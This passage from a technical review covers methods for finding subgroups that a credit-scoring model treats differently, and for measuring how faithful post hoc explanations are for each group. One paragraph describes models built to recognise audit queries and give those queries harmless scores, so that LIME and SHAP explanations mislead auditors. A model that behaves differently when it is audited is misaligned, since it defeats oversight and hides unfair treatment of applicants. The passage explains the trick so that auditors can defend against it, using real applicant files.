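In another experiment, the modeller added meaningless random features and retrained the network. LIME attributed little weight to these features in clusters with a clear rationale, and somewhat more in clusters without one. The modeller concluded that the network was more easily misled about unusual applicants because there were too few to influence training. This would fit the earlier account of how small groups' patterns get lost. But LIME's estimates are noisy, and the noise would be most visible where no real feature has a large attribution. Comparing the accuracy of scores in the two kinds of cluster would help to separate these explanations, but Chan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

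Chan and colleagues also interviewed five data scientists with three months to five years of experience, who each spent an hour with the tool. When comparing clusters, the participants noticed high attributions for features that the developers had scrambled, which led them to suspect overfitting, leaked data or a faulty explanation method. All of them paid close attention to the map, but most distrusted its layout. Their distrust was partly justified, because the software creates some of the visible separation by shrinking distances within clusters by 30% when it places the points that anchor the map. The researchers did not measure whether anyone reached correct conclusions, and they list the lack of quantitative studies as a limitation.

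### Grouping applicants by their most important features

Global Attribution Mapping, the method of Ibrahim and colleagues, groups applicants by which features mattered most to their scores. It drops the signs of the attributions, converts them to shares of the total and ranks them. Write $\sigma(i)$ for the rank of feature $i$ for one applicant and $\sigma_w(i)$ for its share, with $\pi$ for another applicant. One of the two distances they propose is

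$$\sum_i \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i)\,\big(\pi(i)-\sigma(i)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose utilisation, new accounts and late payments have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% for one applicant and 20%, 30% and 50% for another. New accounts rank second for both, so they add nothing to the distance. The other two features each differ by two places in rank, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8. If the second applicant's shares were 80%, 15% and 5%, the features would rank in the same order for both applicants and the distance would be zero, even though utilisation would matter far more to the second applicant's score than to the first's.

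The method then chooses $K$ applicants as centres, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, and replaces each centre with the member closest overall to the others in its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It outputs the size of each group and the attributions of its central member, who is a real applicant.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their two-feature test with LIME on data where each feature was predictive for half the cases, and the method produced groups of almost equal size. In a second version, feature A was predictive for 75% of the data, and the method put 72% of cases in that group. With integrated gradients on the equal halves, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, so at least 390 of the 2,000 cases were in the wrong group. The sizes changed greatly with the baseline record, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no natural way to choose one.

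Two user studies related to credit evaluated the method. In the first, a neural network was trained on seven useful features from the FICO data and three random ones. Its explanation was shown to 55 online workers as a bar chart with the feature names removed. Asked to remove the three least important features, the workers picked the random ones in 94% of cases. In the second study, 55 credit modellers compared the method with SP-LIME, which selects a small, varied set of local explanations. They split almost equally between preferring the method, preferring SP-LIME and having no preference. The first study shows that the network's explanation gave random features little importance and that people could read the chart. Neither study tested whether the groups were right, or whether a lender learned anything from them.

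Clusters can also reflect the model's output. On a standard dataset of iris flowers, the method found three groups that matched the predicted species, with one exception. In lending, a similar result would be one group of likely approvals and another of likely refusals, which the lender could have identified from the scores.

### Searching combinations of protected characteristics

Chang and colleagues define groups by who people are and look for the ones with unusual attributions. Their measure is called feature importance disparity. In the version they use most, the disparity for feature $j$ and group $g$ is

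$$\left|\;\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_i g(x_i)\,\phi_j(x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_j(x_i)\;\right| ,$$

the gap between the group's average attribution and everyone's. Here $\phi_j(x_i)$ is person $i$'s attribution, $g(x_i)$ is 1 for members and 0 for others, and $|g|$ is the number of members. The definition also allows partial membership, so someone with parents of different races could count as half a member of each group.

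Checking every group is impractical. The census data in their experiments have 16 protected features. If each were a yes-or-no trait that a group could require, exclude or ignore, there would be $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, combinations. The search avoids listing them:

1. Compute everyone's attribution for one feature.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this attribution from the protected characteristics.
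3. Propose a group made up of everyone whose predicted attribution is above a threshold.
4. Raise the threshold if the group is too large, lower it if the group is too small, and repeat up to 5,000 times.
5. Keep the group of the right size with the largest disparity, and measure that disparity again on people the search did not use.

The search runs again for unusually low attributions, for every feature, and for several ranges of group size. Chang and colleagues prove that the search gets close to the largest disparity if the third step always proposes the best possible group, which a linear regression does not guarantee. In some of their experiments, a group defined by a single characteristic had a slightly larger disparity than the group the search found. In about half the cases, combining characteristics revealed a larger disparity than any single characteristic did.

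Chang and colleagues used four datasets, on school grades, reoffending, bank marketing and income, and four measures of importance: LIME, SHAP, the slope of the model's output, and the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to the group. They tried the slope on only one dataset. They found large disparities throughout, but the choice of method strongly affected which group came first:

| Data | Largest disparity with LIME | Largest disparity with SHAP |
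|---|---|---|
| School grades | Past failures; alcohol use and urban home | Absences; parents' status and urban home |
| Reoffending | Age; Native American | Age; Asian American |
| Bank marketing | Number of employees; marital status | Interbank interest rate; marital status |
| Income | Age; marital status | Education; Asian American |

Each entry gives the feature, then the main characteristics that define the group. An investigator who used LIME on the income data would look into age and marital status, while one who used SHAP would look into education among Asian Americans.

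Some of the headline figures are also unreliable. Chang and colleagues report that age was 225 times as important for one group in the income data as for the whole population. But the average importance of age across the population was only −0.0007, so almost any group would have a large ratio. The difference described earlier in how absences affected predicted grades came from a dataset of 395 students. Half were in the test sample, so a group making up 2% of that sample would contain about four students.

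A more basic limit is that a feature can have a small disparity even when its effect differs greatly between groups. Chang and colleagues generated an outcome for 4,000 simulated people by adding up three features, but multiplied the second feature by 50 for older Hispanic people. The search found a group that included 64% of the people affected. Being Hispanic had the largest disparity, at 27.1, followed by age at 10.6. The second feature came third, at 1.8, because its values were spread in the same way in both groups, so its positive and negative attributions largely cancelled out. In the new-accounts example they cancel completely, so the disparity for new accounts is zero even though the model treats the groups in opposite ways.

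The search detects groups for which a feature raises or lowers scores on average. It needs data on protected characteristics, which a lender may have to estimate.

### Splitting where effect curves diverge

Trees based on individual curves look directly for changes in a feature's effect. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, start with the individual curves described earlier and subtract each curve's own average, so that only its shape matters. The spread of the curves in a group $N$ is

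$$R(N) = \sum_{z}\sum_{i\in N}\big(c_i(z) - \bar c_N(z)\big)^2 ,$$

where $c_i(z)$ is applicant $i$'s centred curve at value $z$ and $\bar c_N(z)$ is the group's average. The algorithm tries every yes-or-no split on every other feature and chooses the one that leaves the least total spread. It then does the same within each part.

Take 100 applicants from the new-accounts example, 90 with established files and ten new to credit. At zero, one and two new accounts, the centred curves are +10, 0 and −10 for established applicants and −10, 0 and +10 for the others. The average curve is +8, 0 and −8. Each established applicant is 2 points away from it at both ends and each new-to-credit applicant is 18 points away, so

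$$R = 90\,(2^2+2^2) + 10\,(18^2+18^2) = 720 + 6{,}480 = 7{,}200 .$$

Splitting by type of file makes all the curves in each part identical, so the spread falls to zero. The output is a rule with two curves, one falling by 10 points per account and the other rising by 10.

Now suppose the analyst has each applicant's age but not the type of file. Of the 20 applicants under 25, eight are new to credit, and only two of the other 80 are. Splitting at 25 leaves a spread of 3,840 among the younger applicants and 1,560 among the older ones. The total falls by a quarter, to 5,400. If no other split did better, the effect of new accounts would appear in the tree to depend on age, although age is only a proxy for the type of file. The remaining 75% of the spread is a sign that age does not fully explain the differences.

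Real models seldom split this cleanly. Herbinger and colleagues applied REPID to a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The predicted chance of survival fell sharply between infancy and early adulthood for male passengers in the middle and lower classes. It was high at every age for female passengers who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare. For other female passengers, it fell with age. The splits, mainly on sex, class and fare, removed 64% of the spread.

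REPID handles one feature at a time and may return different groups for each. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduced GADGET, which adds up the spread for several features and looks for splits that reduce the total. In the earlier example where new accounts, late payments and rent all had different effects by type of file, one split would serve all three features. GADGET can also use other measures of a feature's effect:

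- Accumulated local effects change a feature only slightly from each applicant's actual value, which avoids most unrealistic records.
- Shapley values divide an interaction among the features involved. When two features interact, each gets half of the effect, so the slopes in each region can be half as steep as those of the individual curves.

A small group can still go unnoticed. If only one applicant in 100 were new to credit, rather than ten, the spread would be 792 instead of 7,200, and a larger interaction elsewhere could then determine the splits. The usual stopping rules also prevent splits that would create very small groups, and most of the experiments with GADGET required at least 40 people in each group.

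### What each method counts as a group

The new-accounts example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose the model takes the type of file as an input, and an analyst computes Shapley values against the whole applicant population. Anyone with exactly one new account has a Shapley value of zero for both features. SUBPLEX would put these applicants together regardless of their type of file, so it could not recover the two groups with any number of clusters.

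Global Attribution Mapping does better here. For established applicants with zero or two new accounts, the number of new accounts gets 90% of the total attribution and the type of file gets 10%. For applicants new to credit, these shares are reversed, so the feature rankings differ between the two groups. The shares are undefined for applicants with one new account. If each group were its own reference population, the number of new accounts would get 100% in both groups, and the method could not tell them apart.

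| Method | What members of a group share | Result in the new-accounts example |
|---|---|---|
| SUBPLEX | Similar attributions | Mixes the two types of file |
| Global Attribution Mapping | The same features ranked highest | Depends on the reference population |
| Feature importance disparity | Protected characteristics | No disparity for new accounts |
| REPID and GADGET, using individual curves | Similar effect curves and a common rule | Splits exactly by type of file |

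The trees are the best starting point for a lender that wants to know whether its model counts a feature differently for different people. In an additive model, all centred curves are the same, so the trees have nothing to split, while the other three methods can still return groups because people's data differ. Clustering is more useful for reviewing the most common reasons for low scores, where it doesn't matter whether the same formula produced two people's scores.

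### Unstable groups and arbitrary numbers of clusters

A common objection to all these methods is that they may produce different groups when an analyst runs them again. K-means can find different clusters from different starting points, and a small change in the data can alter a tree's first split and everything below it. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that trees are unstable, but report that REPID ranked the interactions consistently when they repeated their simulations.

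That reply is weaker when features are strongly correlated. GADGET's developers ran 30 simulations in which one feature reversed the effect of another, and recorded how often the first split used the right feature. It always did when the correlation between the two features was 0.7 or lower. With a correlation of 0.9 and a neural network, the first split used the right feature in 70% of runs with individual curves, 97% with Shapley values and 100% with accumulated local effects. Credit files contain many closely related features, such as the age of the oldest account and the average age of all accounts, so a lender has good reason to prefer accumulated local effects.

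Analysts can measure stability by repeating the whole procedure on different samples of applicants and comparing the groupings. The Rand index, which Chan and colleagues used in their simulation, is the share of pairs of people who are together in both groupings or apart in both. In the test with integrated gradients, at least 19.5% of people were in the wrong one of two groups. An error rate of 19.5% gives an index of about $0.805^2 + 0.195^2 = 0.69$, while random assignment to two equal groups would give about 0.5. A lender should also retrain the model, because two equally accurate models can use different interactions.

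The number of clusters is harder to defend. SUBPLEX leaves it to the analyst. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting from the silhouette score, which for each person is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} ,$$

where $a$ is the average distance to members of the same cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. On the iris data, the average score was 0.65 for two clusters, 0.95 for three and 0.78 for four, which clearly favours three. Results are often less clear. Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, cluster whole models by their feature importances, so that an organisation can choose among them. They cite comparisons in which no single index was consistently the best and different indices recommended different numbers. Their solution is to standardise four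 indices and add them up.

Combining indices makes the choice of how many clusters to use less dependent on any one index, but it cannot show that there are no groups. Kitharidis and colleagues consider between three and 20 clusters, and the silhouette score requires at least two, so an analyst who applied these indices to the attributions from an ordinary scorecard would always get clusters. Trees have arbitrary settings too, such as how much a further split must improve on the last one. But with a tree, a reader can see how much of the spread each split removes and judge whether another group is worth having.

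### False findings and groups that no one can describe

A method that searches many groups and reports the most extreme one will find an apparent difference even when the model treats everyone alike. Suppose attributions have a standard deviation of 10 points and an analyst compares 1,000 separate groups of 50 people. Each group's average has a standard error of 1.4 points. Even with no real differences between the groups, the highest of the 1,000 averages would typically be about 4.6 points above the true mean.

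Measuring the disparity again on new people removes this exaggeration, because the new sample was not used to choose the group. Chang and colleagues did this, and the disparities mostly persisted with LIME and SHAP, but less so with regression coefficients. They also searched simulated data in which the outcome was unrelated to protected characteristics, and the largest disparity was 0.13, compared with 27.1 when they had built in a difference. These checks are good evidence that the search does not mainly find noise, but they do not show that the model uses a different rule for the group, since a real difference in people's data would also persist in a new sample.

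For trees, Herbinger and colleagues offer a check for interactions that a model has learned by chance. An analyst shuffles the outcomes among past borrowers, which breaks any real relationship between outcomes and features, then retrains the model and measures the spread of the curves. After repeating this 100 times, the analyst keeps only the features whose spread in the real model exceeds about 95% of the shuffled results. In a simulation where two features interacted and a third closely resembled one of them, this check nearly always selected the two that interacted. Without it, GADGET also split on the third.

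The check requires retraining the model many times, which a lender may be unable to do if it buys its scores from a vendor. It can also fail when features depend strongly on each other. Herbinger and colleagues call it a detection procedure rather than a formal test, and with 37 features and a 5% threshold, one or two could pass by chance. A lender should use the check only to decide which interactions to remove from the model, not which to leave out of an explanation of the model it uses.

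Even a stable and genuine group is of little use if nobody can describe who is in it. A SUBPLEX cluster is a list of people with similar attributions, who may have nothing else in common. An analyst can try to describe the cluster afterwards. An earlier method called VINE does this by clustering individual curves and fitting a one-question tree to each cluster. In a test by Herbinger and colleagues, VINE started with five clusters and merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves of clearly different shapes. The rules for different clusters can also overlap, so that one person fits several descriptions.

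Trees avoid this problem by considering only groups that a rule can define, but they may need many rules. In a simulation with five true regions, GADGET typically found five using individual curves and seven or nine using accumulated local effects, depending on the model, and it found as many as 16 in one run. The groups from Chang and colleagues' search are harder to describe because membership depends on a weighted sum of characteristics. A group "largely defined" by parents' status and an urban home can include people who have only one of those characteristics.

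Even when the rule that defines a group is clear, the lender may not know who is in it. If a decision tree splits customers by whether their oldest account is less than 24 months old, the group with newer accounts might consist mostly of young adults, recent immigrants or people who have always paid in cash. The lender would need other data to find out, and the answer may determine whether the split is a sensible use of credit history or a proxy for age or national origin.

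## Whether explanations are equally accurate for every group

An explanation can match a model closely for most applicants but poorly for one group, as the earlier rule lists showed. Its fidelity for a group is the share of members for whom it implies the same decision as the model. Suppose a model deducts 10 points per new account if an applicant has an established file. If the applicant is new to credit, it deducts 30 points for the first new account and nothing for the second. The lender approves scores of 605 or more. An analyst explains each group's scores with the straight line that fits them best.

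| New accounts | Established: model | Established: line | New to credit: model | New to credit: line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 640 | 630 | 625 |
| 1 | 630 | 630 | 600 | 610 |
| 2 | 620 | 620 | 600 | 595 |

The line matches the model's decision for every established applicant. Among applicants new to credit, it predicts approval for those with one new account, but the model refuses them. If each group is split equally among applicants with zero, one and two new accounts, fidelity is 100% for established applicants and 67% for those new to credit. If 10% of all applicants are new to credit, overall fidelity is 96.7%.

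Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences in two ways. One is the gap between groups, here 33 points, which they average over all pairs if there are more than two groups. The other is how far the worst-served group falls below overall fidelity, here 30 points. With two groups, if the worst-served one makes up a share $m$ of applicants,

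$$\text{shortfall} = (1-m)\times\text{gap}.$$

### Why a method can fail one group

In the example, the straight line is inaccurate for one group because the model's scores follow a curve for that group. LIME has the same weakness because it fits a linear formula around each applicant. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, argues that minority applicants are often near curved decision boundaries, for instance where several risk factors combine.

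Sparse data make explanations even less accurate for smaller groups. A small decision tree trained to imitate the model across all customers has only a few splits, and, as in training any model, these tend to fit the majority. The model may also behave erratically where its training data included few past borrowers, which makes it harder to imitate there.

Many methods also query the model with artificial records. LIME, like partial dependence curves, relies partly on the model's scores for credit files that no applicant could have. If one group's real files are further from the typical combinations of features, more of that group's explanations may depend on these impossible files.

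Correlated features cause a different error. If utilisation and late payments rise together in one group, an explanation method may attribute a decision to late payments when the model mostly used utilisation. The explanation could still reproduce every decision in that group, so a fidelity score based on decisions would not reveal the mistake.

### The 2022 measurements

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, none of them about lending. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP, small decision trees and additive models. The table shows the gaps in LIME's fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

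| Outcome predicted | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

For the neural network on the bar exam data, the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall figure. Additive models and trees also had gaps between groups, the largest of which was 7.4 points on the bar exam data.

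The group with the least accurate explanations was sometimes the majority. On the income data, the neural network's shortfall was 6.9 points, a third of the 20.6-point gap. By the formula above, the group with the less accurate explanations must have made up about two-thirds of the sample. Men make up about that share of the dataset, so LIME's explanations were less accurate for men.

SHAP had no gaps in fidelity between groups when it used every feature, but this is weak evidence of its quality. Shapley values add up to the applicant's score by construction, so they always reproduce the model's decision. In the earlier example, changing the reference population moved an attribution for new accounts from +10 to +1, yet both explanations would have had perfect fidelity. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

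The researchers also tried to close the gaps. For the trees, they copied records from smaller groups until every group had the same number of examples. This did not reliably narrow the gaps, and in one case it widened the gap substantially. For LIME, they fitted each local formula twice, giving more weight the second time to the cases the first fit got wrong. With neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, but the reduction was statistically significant only on the income data, and only at the 10% level.

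Making the model's own predictions more equal across groups seemed to work better. On the bar exam data, it cut the gap for trees from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the adjusted network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, which made it easy to imitate.

### What causes the gaps

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people in two groups to look for causes of differences in explanation accuracy. They changed one property of the data at a time, trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and explained them with LIME.

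| Property of the data | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|
| One group is small in the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model leaves out a relevant feature | 1.6 points |
| Training data lack part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| A feature predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |

Group size alone mattered little. When the model did not use group membership, the neural network's gap was 0.19 points whether the smaller group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. This may help explain why rebalancing did so little in Balagopalan and colleagues' 2022 study, although they rebalanced the data used to train the explanation rather than the model.

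The 27.6-point gap arose in a neural network that did not have group membership as an input. When group membership was included, the gap was 5.9 points. The larger gap probably arose because the other features largely revealed the group in this simulation, so the network could learn two opposite rules with a sharp bend between them, which a linear formula cannot follow. Logistic regression had a gap of less than one point because it could not learn the two rules. For a lender, LIME may therefore be least reliable when a model has learned to use a feature differently for different groups, which is when subgroup explanations matter most.

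The evidence from real data is weaker. On the income data, where working hours predict income differently for men and women, the gaps ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 points. Including sex as an input made the gaps larger, the opposite of what happened in the simulation. The neural networks' gaps were also much smaller than the 20.6 points that Balagopalan and colleagues found with LIME on the same dataset. The two experiments trained their models differently, so the second is not an exact replication, but the difference in results suggests that the size of a gap depends heavily on the set-up.

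More recent studies have examined models that process or generate text. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that are identical except for words such as "she" and "he", so other differences in the data cannot cause a gap in the accuracy of the explanations. Such pairs are harder to create from credit files, because it is unclear which other entries should change when an applicant's sex is changed.

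In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), large language models wrote the explanations. Certain feature values, rather than a person's group, triggered the models' factual errors, but those values were more common in some groups. For example, if a model often misread the code for "no record of late payment", people with thin files would get more incorrect explanations. The protected characteristic itself was the main influence on which features the explanations covered and how positive they sounded.

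*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports differences between demographic groups on all eight of its measures. The largest were in vocabulary complexity and hedging. These are differences in style and content, so they do not show that the explanations were less accurate for any group.

### When the measure creates the gap

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on logistic regressions and neural networks, using 1,000 German credit records and data on school performance and reoffending. They found statistically significant differences between groups in 18.5% of 162 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

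The main test of fidelity adds a little random noise to every feature except the five that an explanation ranks highest, then measures how much the predicted probability changes. A small change suggests that the explanation identified the features that matter. The change differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons. Seven of those 11 were with neural networks, but all three on the German credit data were with logistic regression.

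At least one of those three cannot come from a worse explanation for one sex. The method ranked features by the slope of the model's output. In a logistic regression with weights $w_j$ and predicted probability $p$, the slope for feature $j$ is

$$p(1-p)\,w_j ,$$

so the features have the same order for everybody. The noise also shifts the log-odds by the same amount on average for everybody. But the resulting change in probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an applicant with a predicted probability of 50% and 0.09 for one at 90%. The test therefore gives worse results for whichever sex has more predictions near 50%, even if every explanation is right.

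Another of their tests compares an explanation's top five features with the five largest weights in a logistic regression. SHAP's results on this test differed significantly between the sexes on the German data. But Shapley values depend on both the weights and how far an applicant is from the average, so the test can count a correct explanation as an error. For example, in the earlier formula $700 - 10a - 2u$, new accounts had the larger weight, but utilisation correctly received the larger attribution, −60 against −30.

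Dai and colleagues also counted how many features had an attribution above a small threshold, and found significant differences between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons. They point out that such a difference may be accurate, since a model may use more features for one group. Forcing explanations to be equally short would then make them less faithful.

### Tests on American credit data

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation tools on models closer to those that lenders use. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, collaborated with researchers at Stanford on the project. They used credit-bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and tested tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

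In one task, the tools had to name four features behind each of 3,000 refusals of a credit card. Nobody knew the correct answers, so Blattner and colleagues devised two indirect tests:

- Find other applicants with nearly the same values for the four features. If the model refuses most of them too, the tool has probably found features that matter.
- Improve the four features and see how far the predicted risk of default falls. It should fall further than when four randomly chosen features improve.

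The best tools, which did well on both simple and complex models, all used SHAP and chose the features that most raised the applicant's predicted risk. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, worked for simple models but did poorly on complex ones. Ignoring the sign is an obvious mistake here, because a feature that helped the applicant, such as a long credit record, could then be listed as a reason for refusing her.

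Even the best tools had limited success with the second test on complex models. When a model has hundreds of features, each has a small weight, so changing four of them without changing closely related ones does not change the prediction much. The first test gave better results because applicants who match on four features also tend to match on related ones. A named feature is therefore best read as representing a set of similar features.

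This also explains most of the disagreement between good tools. One might name mortgage payments 30 days late and another might name payments 60 days late. Once Blattner and colleagues grouped such features together, the good tools mostly agreed. Good and bad tools named few of the same features.

Some tools could also identify features behind differences in predicted risk between demographic groups. Giving the groups the same distribution of those features reduced the differences considerably. But accurately identifying the features does not necessarily show how to remove the differences. Dropping a few of the features from the model made its predictions much less accurate without making it significantly fairer. Automated searches for a fairer model, which considered many features at once, did better.

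### Fair models and fair explanations

Dai and colleagues separate two questions: whether an explanation shows how fair the model is, and whether the explanation method works equally well for every group. A method can work equally well for every group and still misrepresent the model's fairness. Suppose a model approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, and a set of rules imitates it with 90% fidelity in both. If the rules' only errors are refusing people the model approves in the first group and approving people the model refuses in the second, they approve 60% of each group and hide the model's 20-point gap.

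Balagopalan and colleagues proved the general relationship. Let $B_g$ be the model's approval rate in group $g$, and $E_g$ the rate that the explanation implies. Then

$$(E_1 - E_2) - (B_1 - B_2) = (E_1 - B_1) - (E_2 - B_2).$$

The explanation's error in the approval gap equals the difference between its average errors in the two groups. An error is positive when the explanation predicts approval but the model refuses, and negative when it predicts refusal but the model approves. In the example, the average errors are −10 and +10 points, so the explanation understates the gap by 20 points. To check whether an explanation hides unequal treatment, a validator should therefore compare each group's average signed error as well as fidelity.

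In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard focus more on the earlier point that a model can treat groups differently even when their outcomes are equal. They imagine two approved loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The explanations show that the model penalised one more heavily for debt and rewarded the other more for income. Popoola and Sheppard call an explanation fair if people with the same relevant features receive the same explanations on average, regardless of group.

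That definition combines a property of the model with a property of the explanation. If the model treats the two applicants differently, accurate explanations have to differ between them, and identical explanations would hide the problem. A lender should check that the explanation is accurate before using it to judge the model.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that an auditor who can only submit records to a model and observe the scores can never certify that its reasoning is fair. In their proof, a lender's model recognises the auditor's queries and scores them by a harmless rule, while scoring real applicants by an unfair one. Researchers have built such models and used them to produce misleading explanations from both LIME and SHAP, whose artificial records are easy to recognise. The trick depends on the audit records looking different from real ones, so it is much harder if the auditor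 uses real applicants' files and checks the scores against those the lender actually gave.

### Stability as the population changes

An explanation that is accurate today may be wrong next year, because borrowers change and lenders retrain their models. Shivogo (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, retrained boosted trees every year on lending data covering 2015 to 2024 and compared each year's SHAP importances with the previous year's. Treated as lists of numbers, they were almost identical, with a cosine similarity between 0.991 and 0.998, where 1 means the same proportions. A few large importances dominate that measure, though. The rankings were less stable, with a Kendall correlation between 0.758 and 0.912. If there are no ties, the share of feature pairs that swapped order is

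$$\frac{1-\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation, so between 4% and 12% of pairs swapped order from one year to the next.

Shivogo then tried three ways to stabilise the explanations. The most successful replaced SHAP's fixed reference population with recent applicants. The reported figures for the adapted explanations, about 0.995 and 0.89, are within the range for the unadapted ones, so the improvement was modest at best.

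The gap in favourable decisions between demographic groups also fell by 2.6 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy. This came from recalibrating decisions for each group, so it does not show that explanations became more accurate for anyone. The data appear to be simulated, since Shivogo describes them as built to mirror real economic changes and refers to "simulated recessionary conditions". The models predicted default poorly, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.66.

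A more stable explanation can be less accurate. In the downturn years, income and employment became more important to the model and credit score became less important, so an explanation that stayed close to the previous year's ranking would have been out of date.

### What a validator can check

A lender's internal validator can start by measuring fidelity separately for each group, using real applicants whose data was not used to build the explanation. If fidelity is about 90%, the 95% margin of error is 8 percentage points for a group of 50 and 2 points for a group of 1,000.

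She should also measure fidelity separately for approvals and refusals. If a model approves 95% of a group, an explanation that predicts approval for everyone has 95% fidelity but is wrong about every refusal. Because SHAP reproduces scores automatically, she can test it by running Blattner and colleagues' two tests within each group. Comparing the named features with randomly chosen ones for the same applicants also reduces the problem in Dai and colleagues' noise test, because a prediction near 50% is more sensitive to changes to either set of features.

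To check stability, she can recompute each applicant's explanation with new random numbers and a new sample of reference applicants, and record how often the main features change in each group. Those changes are errors of the method, because the model and the applicant are the same. If she also retrains the model on a different sample of borrowers, some changes may be real differences between the two models, so she needs to report the two kinds of change separately. She should also check how large the changes are. On the German data, Dai and colleagues found a significant difference between men and women in how much LIME's explanations varied, but the variation was very small for both.

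Agreement between methods is a weaker check of accuracy. The comparison should be between families of related features, because otherwise good tools will seem to disagree more than they do. Even then, two tools can agree because they share a fault. For example, two versions of SHAP that use the same unsuitable reference population will both understate the effect of new accounts for applicants new to credit.

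Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that if one group still gets worse explanations, it may be more appropriate to choose the method with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group than to make fidelity equal across groups. Under that rule, a method with 97% fidelity in one group and 90% in the other is better than one with 88% in both.

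## Using separate scoring rules for separate groups

To correct an over-generalised rule, a lender has to change the model, because even a faithful explanation leaves the rule as it was. The traditional method is segmentation, which means dividing applicants into groups and building a scorecard for each.

### How lenders segment applicants

A lender might sort applicants with two questions:

1. Has the applicant ever been 90 days late on a debt? If so, she gets the scorecard for previously delinquent applicants.
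2. If not, is her oldest account less than two years old? If so, she gets the scorecard for applicants new to credit, and otherwise the one for established applicants.

The modeller fits a separate logistic regression to the past borrowers in each segment, so opening a new account can lower a score by 15 points on one scorecard and 5 on another. The scorecards can also use different features. The time since the last serious late payment may be a strong predictor for previously delinquent applicants, but other applicants have no such date. The modeller then rescales the scorecards so that a score of 600 means the same odds of repayment on all of them.

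Bijak and Thomas (2012), in *Does segmentation always improve model performance in credit scoring?*, point out that accuracy is only one reason to segment. A bank may also want different cut-offs for different customers, or have more data on some than on others. Modellers often choose the segments from experience, but they can also use a decision tree. In 2006 the scoring company VantageScore combined the two methods, using experience for the first divisions and a preliminary risk score for the later ones.

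### Why points from different scorecards are hard to compare

Fahner, in *Creating Palatable Local Score Explanations for Tree-Segmented Generalized Additive Models*, describes research at FICO on explaining such scores. In a tree-segmented additive model, a short decision tree assigns each applicant to a segment, and an additive model for that segment computes the score. Each scorecard is additive, but the model as a whole is not, because a feature's effect depends on the segment. Being in a segment also affects the score. Fahner therefore separates the two contributions:

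$$f(x) = \bar f + \big(\bar f_s - \bar f\big) + \sum_j \big(g_{j,s}(x_j) - \bar g_{j,s}\big).$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average score of all applicants and $\bar f_s$ is the average in the applicant's segment $s$. The points for feature $j$ on that segment's scorecard are $g_{j,s}(x_j)$, and $\bar g_{j,s}$ is their average within the segment.

In this invented example, an applicant's oldest account turns two years old, which moves her from the new-to-credit scorecard to the established one:

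| Contribution | At 23 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 630 | 630 |
| Segment | −30 | +30 |
| Utilisation | −10 | −25 |
| Age of oldest account | +10 | −40 |
| Score | 600 | 595 |

Her score falls by 5 points although she has done nothing differently. The two figures for utilisation may differ because the established scorecard penalises high utilisation more heavily, or only because each figure is calculated with its own segment as the reference population. A reader who compared them might wrongly think that she had borrowed more.

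She also needs an explanation of the −30 points for her first segment, since "you were in segment two" would mean little to her. Fahner uses Shapley values to divide these points among the features that define the segments. Suppose that 20% of applicants have a past delinquency and average 540 points, 10% are new to credit and average 600, and 70% are established and average 660. Suppose also that young files are equally common among applicants with and without a past delinquency.

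- Clean record first: giving everyone a clean record raises the average from 630 to 652.5, a gain of 22.5. Making every file young then lowers it to 600, a loss of 52.5.
- Young file first: making every file young lowers the average to 588, a loss of 42. Giving everyone a clean record then raises it to 600, a gain of 12.

The averages are +17.25 for her clean record and −47.25 for her young file, which add up to −30. The age of her oldest account also earned her 10 points within the segment, so its total contribution is −37.25. Fahner applies the Shapley calculation only to a small tree that predicts the segment-level part, which avoids some of the problems that correlated features cause when the calculation covers the whole model.

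### One rule, interactions or separate models

A lender that suspects its scoring rule is over-generalised can choose among three main designs. The last column of the table assumes three segments and ten features with four ranges each.

| Design | What can differ between segments | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled rule | Nothing | 31 |
| One model with interactions | The starting score and the effects of two chosen features | 45 |
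| Separate models | Everything | 93 |

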